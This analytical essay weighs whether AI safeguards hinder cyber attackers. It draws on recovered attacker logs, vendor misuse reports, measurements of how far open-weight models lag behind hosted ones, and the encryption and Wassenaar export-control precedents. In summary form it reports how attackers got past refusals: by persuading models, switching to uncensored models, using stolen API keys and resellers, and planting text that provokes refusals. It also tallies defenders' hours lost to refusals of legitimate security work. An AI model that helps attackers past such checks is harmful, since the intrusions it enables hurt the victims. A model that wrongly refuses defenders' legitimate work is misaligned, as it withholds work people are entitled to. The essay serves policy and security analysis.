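Many attackers use models that have safeguards. Researchers who recovered attackers' files in 2026 found that the attackers had worked mostly with commercial hosted models, the same kind that refuse defenders' requests. The safeguards on those models rarely stopped the attackers, so vendors may be right that safeguards do little against them, though not for the reason vendors usually give.

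### The symmetry argument

Adversary symmetry, the idea that defenders must have whatever attackers have, usually appears as a slogan. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Attackers have models as capable as the best hosted ones, and theirs have no limits.
2. So safeguards bind only defenders.
3. So defenders should have models without limits.

The opening premise contains three claims: that attackers can get an unrestricted model, that they use it, and that it does their work as well as a hosted one would. The first is hard to dispute, since 10a Labs counted thousands of uncensored models. The third matters most, because safeguards have still hindered an attacker who gives up a better model to avoid them.

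Safeguards restrict only defenders if refusals, account monitoring and bans don't hinder attackers at all. Attackers might have switched to unrestricted models, or they might still be using hosted models and getting past the limits. Better safeguards would be useless in the first case but might help a good deal in the second.

The conclusion also requires that defenders benefit from an unrestricted model much as attackers do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts this, and its *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) starts from the position that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One likely reason is that an AI agent may break the network it is exploring, which matters much more to the network's owner than to an attacker.

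The argument also implies that defenders already have what it concludes they should get, because if attackers can download an unrestricted model as good as the best hosted ones, defenders can too. Davis, writing for Splunk, says there is no secret model built for attack, and that the "malicious" models are often ordinary open models with their safety filters removed.

### What attackers left behind

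The most detailed single case comes from a server that an intruder was using to attack other companies. The server's owner copied the intruder's working files and gave them to security researchers. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and records of break-ins at 14 or more companies. Claude raised nine policy violations and Codex raised one. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), most came late, when the intruder asked how to make money from data he had already stolen. The logs don't show whether he made any money.

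The researchers fared worse than the intruder, running into several Claude policy violations just while building a program to read the logs. This supports the vendors' complaint better than most of the evidence they cite, because it shows one provider's models helping an attacker and then obstructing the people who investigated him. The comparison isn't quite fair, though. The intruder used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS describes as at least a generation old, and the researchers may have used a newer model with stricter limits.

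A more varied set of logs supports the same conclusion. In a study dated 4 August 2026, Cisco Talos examined records that attackers had accidentally exposed online from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and the programming tool Cursor. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes the tools as "mostly closed AI models". Talos concluded that the safeguards gave little protection because most of the attackers got past them without sophisticated techniques.

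Three weeks later, Bianco's essay for Cisco Talos described an adversary "running at full throttle with no guardrails", although his colleagues had just found adversaries who faced guardrails and mostly got past them. One of them, Nick Biasini, told Axios he had hoped the models would offer more protection, but accepted that they also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

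One of the Talos cases fits Bianco's account. A Spanish-speaking attacker looking for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram spent a long time trying to persuade a model with safeguards to help. He then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly, and in at least one case his agent copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users. Another case fits less well. Someone who understood little programming used AI to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, apparently from nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model began refusing requests only after it had written the basic tool, but Talos thought that fixing the tool's faults would require constantly arguing with the model, so the late refusals were still an obstacle.

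The safeguards were also inconsistent. In one set of 64 sessions, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but it helped with other attacks whose legitimacy was just as doubtful. When beginners asked for help breaking into named companies' systems, the models often required proof of permission.

Recovered logs probably exaggerate how many attackers use hosted models. The programs people use to reach these models save conversations on the user's computer, and only a careless user leaves them where a stranger will find them. A disciplined group with a private model and a locked-down server would be much less likely to appear in recovered logs. The logs probably also exaggerate how badly safeguards work, because an attacker who gave up after the first refusal would have left very little to recover.

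### What the AI companies and the NCSC can see

AI companies have many more cases, but each sees only its own users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included a suspected Russian espionage group, a team of Chinese-speaking hackers, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, and a lone political activist who broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations he was tracking. These cases prove that some serious attackers use a hosted model, but they can't show what share do, because Anthropic could see only those who used Claude and says it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

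All the hacking cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, and notes that these two models' safeguards greatly limit how much they can help an attacker. This is weak evidence that strict safeguards help. But attackers had only had access to Fable 5 since June, and the report would not include any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

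In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the total number of bans is higher. The share they rated medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but Anthropic's bans hadn't driven the more dangerous users away.

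OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024. This total isn't comparable with Anthropic's 832, because a network can contain many accounts and OpenAI's total includes propaganda and scams. OpenAI also reported no evidence that its models had given attackers "novel offensive capabilities". That finding dates from October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's own test models broke into Hugging Face, so it may not hold for newer models.

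Attackers also combine models. In the cases covered by Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), they typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with something else. One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing software that it meant to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also confirmed that one group it had disrupted was the same one Anthropic had recently reported. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different models at different stages. Such attackers still face safeguards, but a refusal may affect only one part of their work.

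Attackers' choice of what to steal suggests what they value. The activist in Anthropic's report worked for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a hosted model at the owner's expense. A Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. This effort suggests that attackers consider these models better than unrestricted ones, though stolen keys are also useful for other reasons. According to Anthropic, a thief can resell them, run up someone else's bill and hide behind the owner's name. The extortionist may also have wanted to resell access to the unreleased model, but it would have had little resale value unless buyers also expected it to be better.

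The best official support for the opening premise comes from the NCSC. Its blog post of 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), describes attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI models through an attack. Their makers originally intended them for authorised testing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the attacks' low cost largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

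Attackers who run an open model themselves can switch off its safeguards. But those who buy access from an illegal reseller are usually using a hosted model through someone else's account, with the provider's safeguards still running. Martin gives no figures for how many attackers do each, so the post can't show that most attackers now work without limits.

| Source | Count | What it can see | What it is likely to miss |
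|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Guru and colleagues) | 832 banned accounts in a year | What users asked Claude to do | Other companies' models, self-run models, undetected misuse |
| OpenAI | Over 40 networks since February 2024, for all kinds of abuse | What users asked OpenAI's models to do | The same, for OpenAI |
| OALABS | One intruder, over 1,000 sessions, 10 policy violations | Whole conversations, including refusals | Every other attacker |
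| Cisco Talos | Case studies from exposed logs | Several companies' models side by side | Careful attackers and those who gave up early |
| NCSC | None published in Martin's report | Attacks on organisations, whichever model the attacker used | Attacks that nobody reports, and perhaps the model behind some of the others |

In June 2025, Schneier (2025) predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that within a year attackers would run their models locally, where AI companies could no longer see them. A year later, many evidently had not. Judging by the NCSC's post, some have since. The AI companies' reports are a poor way to find out how many, because an attacker who switches to a private model disappears from them just like one who gives up.

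### States, criminals and beginners

Refusals probably matter least to states, which can pay for hardware and specialists. Some may have moved to private models after bans, as Bianco writes, but others were still using Claude in 2026. The Russian group in Anthropic's report, whose activity fits public accounts of the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, used Claude to rebuild malware automatically whenever security products detected it.

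A spy has more to fear from monitoring. Because the group planned and ran its operations through Claude, Anthropic could identify more than 20 organisations the group was targeting and share intelligence with the authorities. If the group had used a private model, no AI company would have seen this activity. Microsoft had described the group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026, so at least part of the activity has a second source.

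Not all espionage groups are rich. The Chinese-speaking team targeted roughly 50 organisations, and two of its members were undergraduates. A team like that might find a private system harder to set up than Bianco's account suggests.

Organised criminals can often avoid bans by using other people's accounts. A ShinyHunters affiliate took an API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. If the provider cancels such a key, the company that owns it loses service and the thief looks for another. But buying access on the criminal market is risky. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to "Claude", supplied a different model and stole the buyers' login details. Bans and identity checks help create demand for such resellers, and this adds some cost and risk for criminals, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

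Refusals probably stop beginners most often, since beginners know the least about alternatives. How much this achieves depends on how much AI would have helped them, and the evidence on that conflicts. Cisco Talos found that attackers' existing skill largely determined their results. Beginners ended up with crude tools they couldn't improve, while experts made large gains. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score (0.28), so it accounts for about 8% of the variation.

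The two studies measured different things. The risk score rates how worrying a case is based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. Guru and colleagues say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Talos looked at what attackers had managed to build, which can be poor even when a beginner's request is alarming.

The intruder in the OALABS case was inexperienced too, and he still broke into 14 companies. He gave vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest. An expert can correct a weaker model's mistakes, but this man probably couldn't have, so losing access to a strong hosted model might have hurt him more than it would an expert. One of the OALABS researchers thinks a less restrictive model such as Kimi could likely have done the same work, but doesn't report testing this. If the researcher is right, more refusals would only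 have sent the intruder to another model.

### Baloo's case for restriction, and her reply

Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and head of security at the security company Aisle, opposes tight restrictions on AI models that can hack. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, the interviewer first asked her to make the best case for these restrictions, and her version is fairer than most vendors'.

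Baloo's case for restriction is mainly about beginners. A capable model lets anyone draw on years of accumulated knowledge, so unrestricted access increases the number of people who can carry out a sophisticated attack. The most skilled state hackers already can. Access controls won't stop determined attackers, but they can slow the spread of new techniques, raise attackers' costs and give defenders more time. Baloo compares them to export controls on advanced hardware, which are imperfect but may be useful.

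She replies that nobody can separate attack from defence in practice, because both need the same abilities. In her view, the export controls on encryption in the 1990s mainly delayed defenders. She also thinks policymakers wrongly assume that the two sides start out equal, when defenders are always short of time, people and tools, and attackers rarely wait for a budget. She thinks the right question is whether the total benefit to defence outweighs the advantage to attackers. The American government weighs the two this way, she notes, when it decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret.

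Baloo doesn't deny that restrictions slow some attackers, but she says they hurt security teams "a lot more" and gives no figures to support this. The encryption comparison is weaker than it looks, because encryption mostly protects whoever uses it, while a model that writes exploits can be used to harm other people. The government's process for software flaws doesn't especially favour openness either, since officials can decide to keep a flaw secret.

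Her point about unequal starting positions is stronger, but it creates a problem for adversary symmetry, because giving both sides the same model would leave attackers ahead. According to Martin, the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, which suggests that most victims needed basic security more than an unrestricted model.

Baloo advises heads of security to assume that their adversaries have capable models. This is sensible, since an organisation that prepares for a strong attacker will usually cope with a weak one. But a worst-case assumption made for planning is not evidence that safeguards never affect attackers.

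### Counting what safeguards prevent

A short formula shows which facts the dispute depends on:

Harmful tasks prevented = requests × share blocked × (1 − share that switch × how well the substitute works)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that attackers make 1,000 harmful requests to a hosted model and its safeguards block 800 of them. In 40% of the blocked cases, the attacker gives up, which prevents 320 tasks. In the other 480, the attacker switches to a weaker unrestricted model, which completes 70% of the tasks, so 336 succeed and 144 fail. The safeguards have therefore prevented 320 + 144 = 464 harmful tasks.

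| Assumption | Share blocked | Share that switch | How well the substitute works | Harmful tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 80% | 60% | 70% | 464 |
| Some switch, at no loss | 80% | 60% | 100% | 320 |
| Everyone switches, at some loss | 80% | 100% | 70% | 240 |
| Everyone switches, at no loss | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Safeguards seldom block anything | 1% | 60% | 70% | About 6 |

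The vendors' claim holds only if every blocked attacker switches to a substitute that works just as well. In that case, the safeguards prevent nothing, however many requests they block. If some attackers don't switch, or the substitute is worse, the safeguards prevent some tasks. With a substitute 70% as good, they prevent 240 tasks even though every blocked attacker switches.

The last row is closer to what the recovered logs show. Ten policy violations in over 1,000 sessions is about 1%, and the share of individual requests must have been lower, because a session can contain many requests. The safeguards achieve almost nothing in this case either, but the provider could change that by blocking more. That wouldn't help if everyone could switch at no loss. This figure would be a poor guess for a newer model such as Fable 5.1, whose safeguards, by Anthropic's account, block nearly all offensive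 security work.

The values also depend on who sends the requests. If all 1,000 came from a state group that always switched and lost only a tenth of the model's usefulness, the safeguards would prevent 80 tasks. If they came from beginners, 30% of whom switched to something half as good, the safeguards would prevent 680. One successful state operation might do more damage than hundreds of beginners' tasks would have done, but the formula counts every task equally.

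How well a substitute works also depends on the job. Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the banned Claude accounts were used to seek help building attack tools, while only 6.5% were used to move through a network the attacker had already entered. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months. That gap may matter little for a simple tool but a lot for an agent that has to adapt inside an unfamiliar network. The formula also leaves out monitoring and bans. A provider that misses a harmful request may still notice the pattern a week later, close the account and warn the victim.

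Defenders' losses should be counted too. Suppose the same model also receives 99,000 legitimate security requests and wrongly blocks 2% of them, or 1,980. If each block takes someone 15 minutes to deal with, defenders lose 495 hours, or slightly more than an hour for each of the 464 harmful tasks prevented. If the safeguards wrongly block 10%, defenders lose 2,475 hours, more than five for each task. If every attacker switches at no loss, defenders lose those hours for nothing. Losing an hour is much easier to justify for preventing a break-in at a hospital than for preventing a clumsy phishing email, so even accurate rates wouldn't settle the argument without some idea of the harm.

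But defenders can switch models too. If an unrestricted model does an attacker's work as well as a safeguarded one, it should do much of a defender's work just as well, and a blocked analyst would lose only the time it takes to switch. The vendors' argument therefore requires switching to be much easier for attackers than for defenders. That may often be true, because a company has to spend money and get approvals before it can run its own model. An attacker with a stolen key to a hosted model avoids both, but that model still has its safeguards on.

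## If the capability will spread anyway, what do safeguards gain?

Safeguards can gain time. In 2026 tests, the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best hosted ones at security work, so a safeguard that holds can keep a new hacking ability from many attackers for about that long. Defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws, though so far they have been much better at finding flaws than at fixing them.

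### From "eventually" to "why bother?"

The inevitability argument includes a step, the third below, that the people who make it rarely write down:

1. Whatever the best hosted models can do now, models without limits will do later.
2. Attackers will then have the same ability.
3. An ability that attackers get later does as much harm as one they get now.
4. So restricting hosted models gains nothing.

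Few people dispute the first two steps. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, it wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). IBM's Jeff Crume says that even if every responsible developer installs guardrails, "it only takes one bad guy" to get around them.

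The third step is the doubtful one. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with good tools. Such a burglar will eventually open any safe, but the delay is worth paying for if a guard is on the way.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, makes a version of the argument that doesn't need the third step. In a post that Forlini quotes, he saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". If attackers can already do a task with a downloaded model, a safeguard against that task gains little. But this is no reason to drop safeguards on tasks that open-weight models still fail, so the argument depends on which tasks those are.

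The lag before a capability spreads comes from the leading companies' money, chips and skill, but safeguards make attackers wait through it. Without them, attackers could use the hosted model on the day it came out. Safeguards that block only some misuse give only part of the delay. The intruders whose logs researchers recovered in 2026 mostly used hosted models and met few refusals, so they hardly had to wait.

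### How far behind are open-weight models?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by finding the older hosted model that a new open-weight one matches. For its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

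The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar estimate. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's security ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The research group Epoch AI has also made estimates for both security and general ability.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
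|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, during 2025 | Releases from January to September 2025 | Security | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short security tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several security tests combined | About 4 months |
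| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Several security tests combined | 6 to 7 months |

It is hard to tell from these figures whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had shrunk since 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer lag in October than AISI found on its short tasks in July, but the two groups used different tests. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

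A four-month lag can also mean a large difference in ability, because hosted models improve unevenly. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2 was still at the level hosted models had reached before them. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and scores how far it gets towards a complete exploit for each. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. CAISI tested the hosted models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the scores measure what those models can do, which is more than an ordinary customer would get.

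Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, narrowed the gap in July. In the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. But it never produced an exploit that could run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Sacks's argument therefore clearly failed on some tasks in July.

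That answer may have held for only a month. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without human help. They work at Anthropic, which benefits if people see a rival's open model as dangerous. But the comparison also supports the inevitability argument against Anthropic's own restrictions. If they are right, the ability took about four and a half months to spread, from 7 April to 25 August.

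Epoch AI's October estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, implies something less dramatic, since six or seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both could be right, because a model may sometimes build a complete exploit and still do worse across a wide range of tests. Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, are consistent with this. GLM-5.3 was level with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5 against 83.8) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4 against 78.0). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, a record for an open model.

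Hosted models have meanwhile improved. In December, AISI (2026) reported on Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their security safeguards off, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models available in the summer, never did. Each ability may eventually spread, but attackers who rely on open-weight models are still working with the abilities that hosted models had a few months earlier.

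### Level with Mythos, or with something weaker?

Vendors and journalists have often described the gap as smaller than it is in tests. IBM's article describes GLM-5.2 as "on par with Anthropic's Mythos in terms of benchmarks", without naming any benchmarks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) compares GLM-5.2's skill as an agent with that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are weaker than Mythos. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored only a little over half as much as either of them.

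IBM's claim may be a shortened version of a more careful one. According to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), a ChinaTechNews story, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June that researchers found GLM-5.2 level with Mythos "in some bug-finding scenarios" and behind American models in other areas. IBM's article doesn't limit the comparison to some kinds of bug-finding, which matters because finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack on it.

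IBM also describes GLM-5.2 as having no guardrails. CAISI found that the model refused most requests with an openly criminal purpose, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't mention a crime. IBM's description is therefore roughly accurate for attackers who don't reveal their motives.

Bianco claims in the Talos essay that open-weight models had closed most of the gap in reasoning. This is true on exams. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, and the two were about equal in school mathematics. But CAISI found a much wider gap on security work, which is the performance a security team needs to know about when choosing a model.

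### What the months can buy

AISI calls the lag "preparation time". Defenders with the best hosted models can look for flaws that attackers' models can't find yet. If defenders fix a flaw and get the fix onto people's machines before attackers' models can find it, attackers will be too late to exploit it.

Suppose defenders need T months to find a flaw, repair it and install the repair everywhere, and attackers get the ability to find it L months after defenders do. The flaw is then open to attack for T − L months, or not at all if T is smaller than L. With a lag of five months, a flaw that takes four months to find and repair everywhere is never exposed, and one that takes seven months is exposed for two. If attackers had started with the same model on the same day as defenders, the second flaw would have been exposed for all seven months.

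The delay can therefore help even if defenders don't finish their repairs in time. It helps least when nobody ever repairs the flaw, because an attacker who wanted to steal a customer database still steals it, only five months later. In that case the third step of the inevitability argument is roughly true, so it matters how many flaws people repair.

The capability also becomes cheap when the delay ends. AISI estimated that one full run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with the older Claude models and $46 with GLM-5.2. A run with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far, cost $1.19.

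### Are defenders using the time?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues say the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Repairs have been far slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, from November 2026, reports the security firm VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed more than two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

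The true share is probably higher. Maintainers may fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, companies in the programme may have fixed flaws in their own products that were never listed in it, and some reports were presumably recent. The count also gives trivial and disastrous flaws equal weight. Even if the real figure were several times larger, most of the flaws would still have been unfixed when a comparable model became available to everyone.

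Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) explains why finding vulnerabilities is easier than fixing them. Attackers may adapt in days or weeks, but defenders often need months or years to assess, test, approve and install a repair. A team with modern automated systems can install one in hours, while a factory may have to stop production first. If an organisation can't keep up with repairs, the Alliance writes, AI "simply creates a more accurate backlog". Volunteers who maintain free software have the same problem. Jaya Baloo told Help Net Security that AI-generated reports were overwhelming them, and that the maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, was taking a month off from reviewing them.

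This weakens the AI companies' case for delay, because defenders mostly haven't used the time that delay has given them. It also weakens the vendors' remedy. If repairs are the bottleneck, giving more people a model that finds flaws will lengthen the queue unless they also use it to write and test repairs. Safeguards can also waste some of the time they are meant to provide, when a false positive stops someone repairing a flaw.

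In free software, a security fix is often public before users receive it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and colleagues at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest took 12 hours. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the visitor's computer.

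The researchers had spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including preparation, and about as much again on Google Chrome, where similar attacks failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired after the researchers reported it. So the result doesn't show that any beginner could do this for $1,000, but a head start in finding flaws can become a disadvantage if repairs are public for weeks before users can install them. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to install, and releasing them faster.

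### Was the delay needed?

Defenders' slowness would matter less if these models arrived without doing harm. Lambert, whose newsletter generally defends open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected more attacks but no sudden change in risk. He also pointed out that little seemed to have happened in the month since Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

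A run of critical flaws in widely used software then followed, which people in the field called "Black October". On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software.

September may have been quiet because the danger had always been exaggerated, or because partners had spent the months since April repairing the worst flaws. To tell which, we would need to know how many of the flaws that attackers tried in the autumn had already been repaired, and nobody seems to have published that. A burst of disclosures is also ambiguous, since defenders disclose flaws in order to repair them. The NCSC has seen attacks rise since September, which fits the arrival of GLM-5.3, but the agency also blames illegal resellers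 of hosted models.

A separate complaint is about who gets the head start. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access that Mythos represents, and argued that small security teams and developers of free software should have advanced tools too. Baloo makes a similar point in Help Net Security. Large companies can make up for a missing tool with staff and money, but small ones can't, and small teams maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on. This is a good reason to widen trusted access quickly, but it doesn't show that attackers should get the model on the same day as defenders.

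Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, opposes publishing any model with dangerous abilities. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. If he is right, a delay helps the slowest defenders most, although they are also the least likely to make use of it before it ends.

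### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Chips are the most obvious influence. Chinese laboratories had been using advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. That month, The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to at least a year if it loses this access entirely.

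If Moonshot now releases a major model every six months, slowing to one every twelve would add about three months to the lag rather than double it, assuming each new model was as close to the leaders as before. This is because the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. Other laboratories might also release something better in between.

Open developers can shorten their lag through better training, without a larger model. According to eWeek, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the improvement to further training. Distillation could also help open developers catch up, and theft of a leading model's weights would end the lag for that model at once.

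Developers of open-weight models can also choose to delay release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of security checks. noze's *GLM-5.3* records that it published them three days early, on 25 August. That left eleven days, which is enough time to test a model, but few organisations could repair much in that time.

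### The encryption precedent

Critics of restrictions often cite the US export controls on encryption. In the 1990s, US companies could sell strong encryption at home but generally had to weaken what they exported, so some web browsers had a separate international version with shorter keys. Strong encryption spread anyway, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

Many servers and browsers kept supporting the weak keys so that they would work with old software. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that let someone who controlled part of a network make a modern connection use the old short keys, and then break them. A rule meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners was still endangering ordinary users, including Americans, fifteen years after the government had largely abandoned it.

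This supports Baloo's view that the controls mainly delayed defenders, who had nothing to gain from the delay because they were waiting for the protection itself. It also shows that a restriction can do harm long after everyone has stopped wanting it.

Safeguards differ from the encryption rules, which were so damaging because they weakened the products people relied on. When Fable refuses an analyst's request, the company still has the same software and defences as before. A hosted model runs on the provider's own computers, so the provider can also loosen a safeguard for every customer in a day, which was impossible with old keys on machines all over the world.

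The closest AI parallel to FREAK is the text that some malware writers plant to provoke refusals. If a provider uses fallback, this text might push a defender's scanner onto a weaker model, much as the 2015 attacks pushed browsers onto weaker keys. But the provider can change the classifier centrally.

### The Wassenaar precedent

The other common precedent is export controls on hacking tools. About forty countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2013 they added controls related to "intrusion software", largely because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. The new controls covered systems for creating, operating and delivering such software, and the technology for developing it.

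In 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to apply these controls, and security companies and researchers objected that it would cover their ordinary work. A researcher might have needed a licence to explain a flaw to a foreign software maker, or even to a colleague in another country. The department withdrew the draft, and in 2017 the members added exemptions for disclosing flaws and responding to incidents. A narrower American rule followed in 2021.

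Baloo recalls having to keep offensive tools off the Wassenaar list. Some controls did get onto it, but objectors stopped the broad American version. The episode supports the complaint that rules about techniques tend to restrict defenders too. It supports the inevitability argument less, because the dispute was mainly about the rule's breadth, and members narrowed the controls but kept them. The exemptions resemble trusted access more than a model without limits.

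The comparison with export rules also exaggerates what a refusal does. Someone who broke an export rule could face prosecution, while an analyst whom Claude refuses may still do the work by hand, send it to a colleague abroad or try another model. Governments took four years to correct the Wassenaar text and six to replace the American draft, whereas Anthropic began letting Fable search source code for flaws three months after launch.

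## How do these arguments affect what security teams buy?

Vendors and advisers tell security teams to count their models' refusals and to keep a model that won't refuse. There is little evidence that many teams have changed what they buy as a result. The US government made the clearest changes to buying terms, for its own reasons.

### Why buyers depend on marketing

A buyer can seldom tell whether a security product works. If a year passes without incident, the product may have stopped every attack, or nobody may have attacked. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when only sellers know how good their goods are. Buyers offer a price based on average quality, so sellers drop out if their goods are better and cost more to make, and average quality falls. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied the idea to security software in 2001.

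Good firms therefore look for indirect ways to prove their skill. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue in *A tale of two cybers* that public reports on hackers are one such way. A firm that publishes an analysis of a government's malware invites readers to conclude that it can protect them too, although the analysis doesn't test that. The paper quotes a researcher then at the antivirus company Kaspersky, who called the intended result "a PR-coup".

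If the reports are advertising, firms should write most about threats to people who can pay. The three researchers collected 629 public reports by security firms from 2009 to 2018. Only 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, such as activists and journalists, and 22 (4%) made it their main subject. Civil society made up 36% of the targets in one phishing campaign by the Russian group APT28, but only 15 of the firms' 57 reports on APT28 mentioned civil society.

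The counts can't prove that profit explains the gap. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, one of the independent research centres whose reports the study compares with those of the firms. But Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that such centres choose their subjects too.

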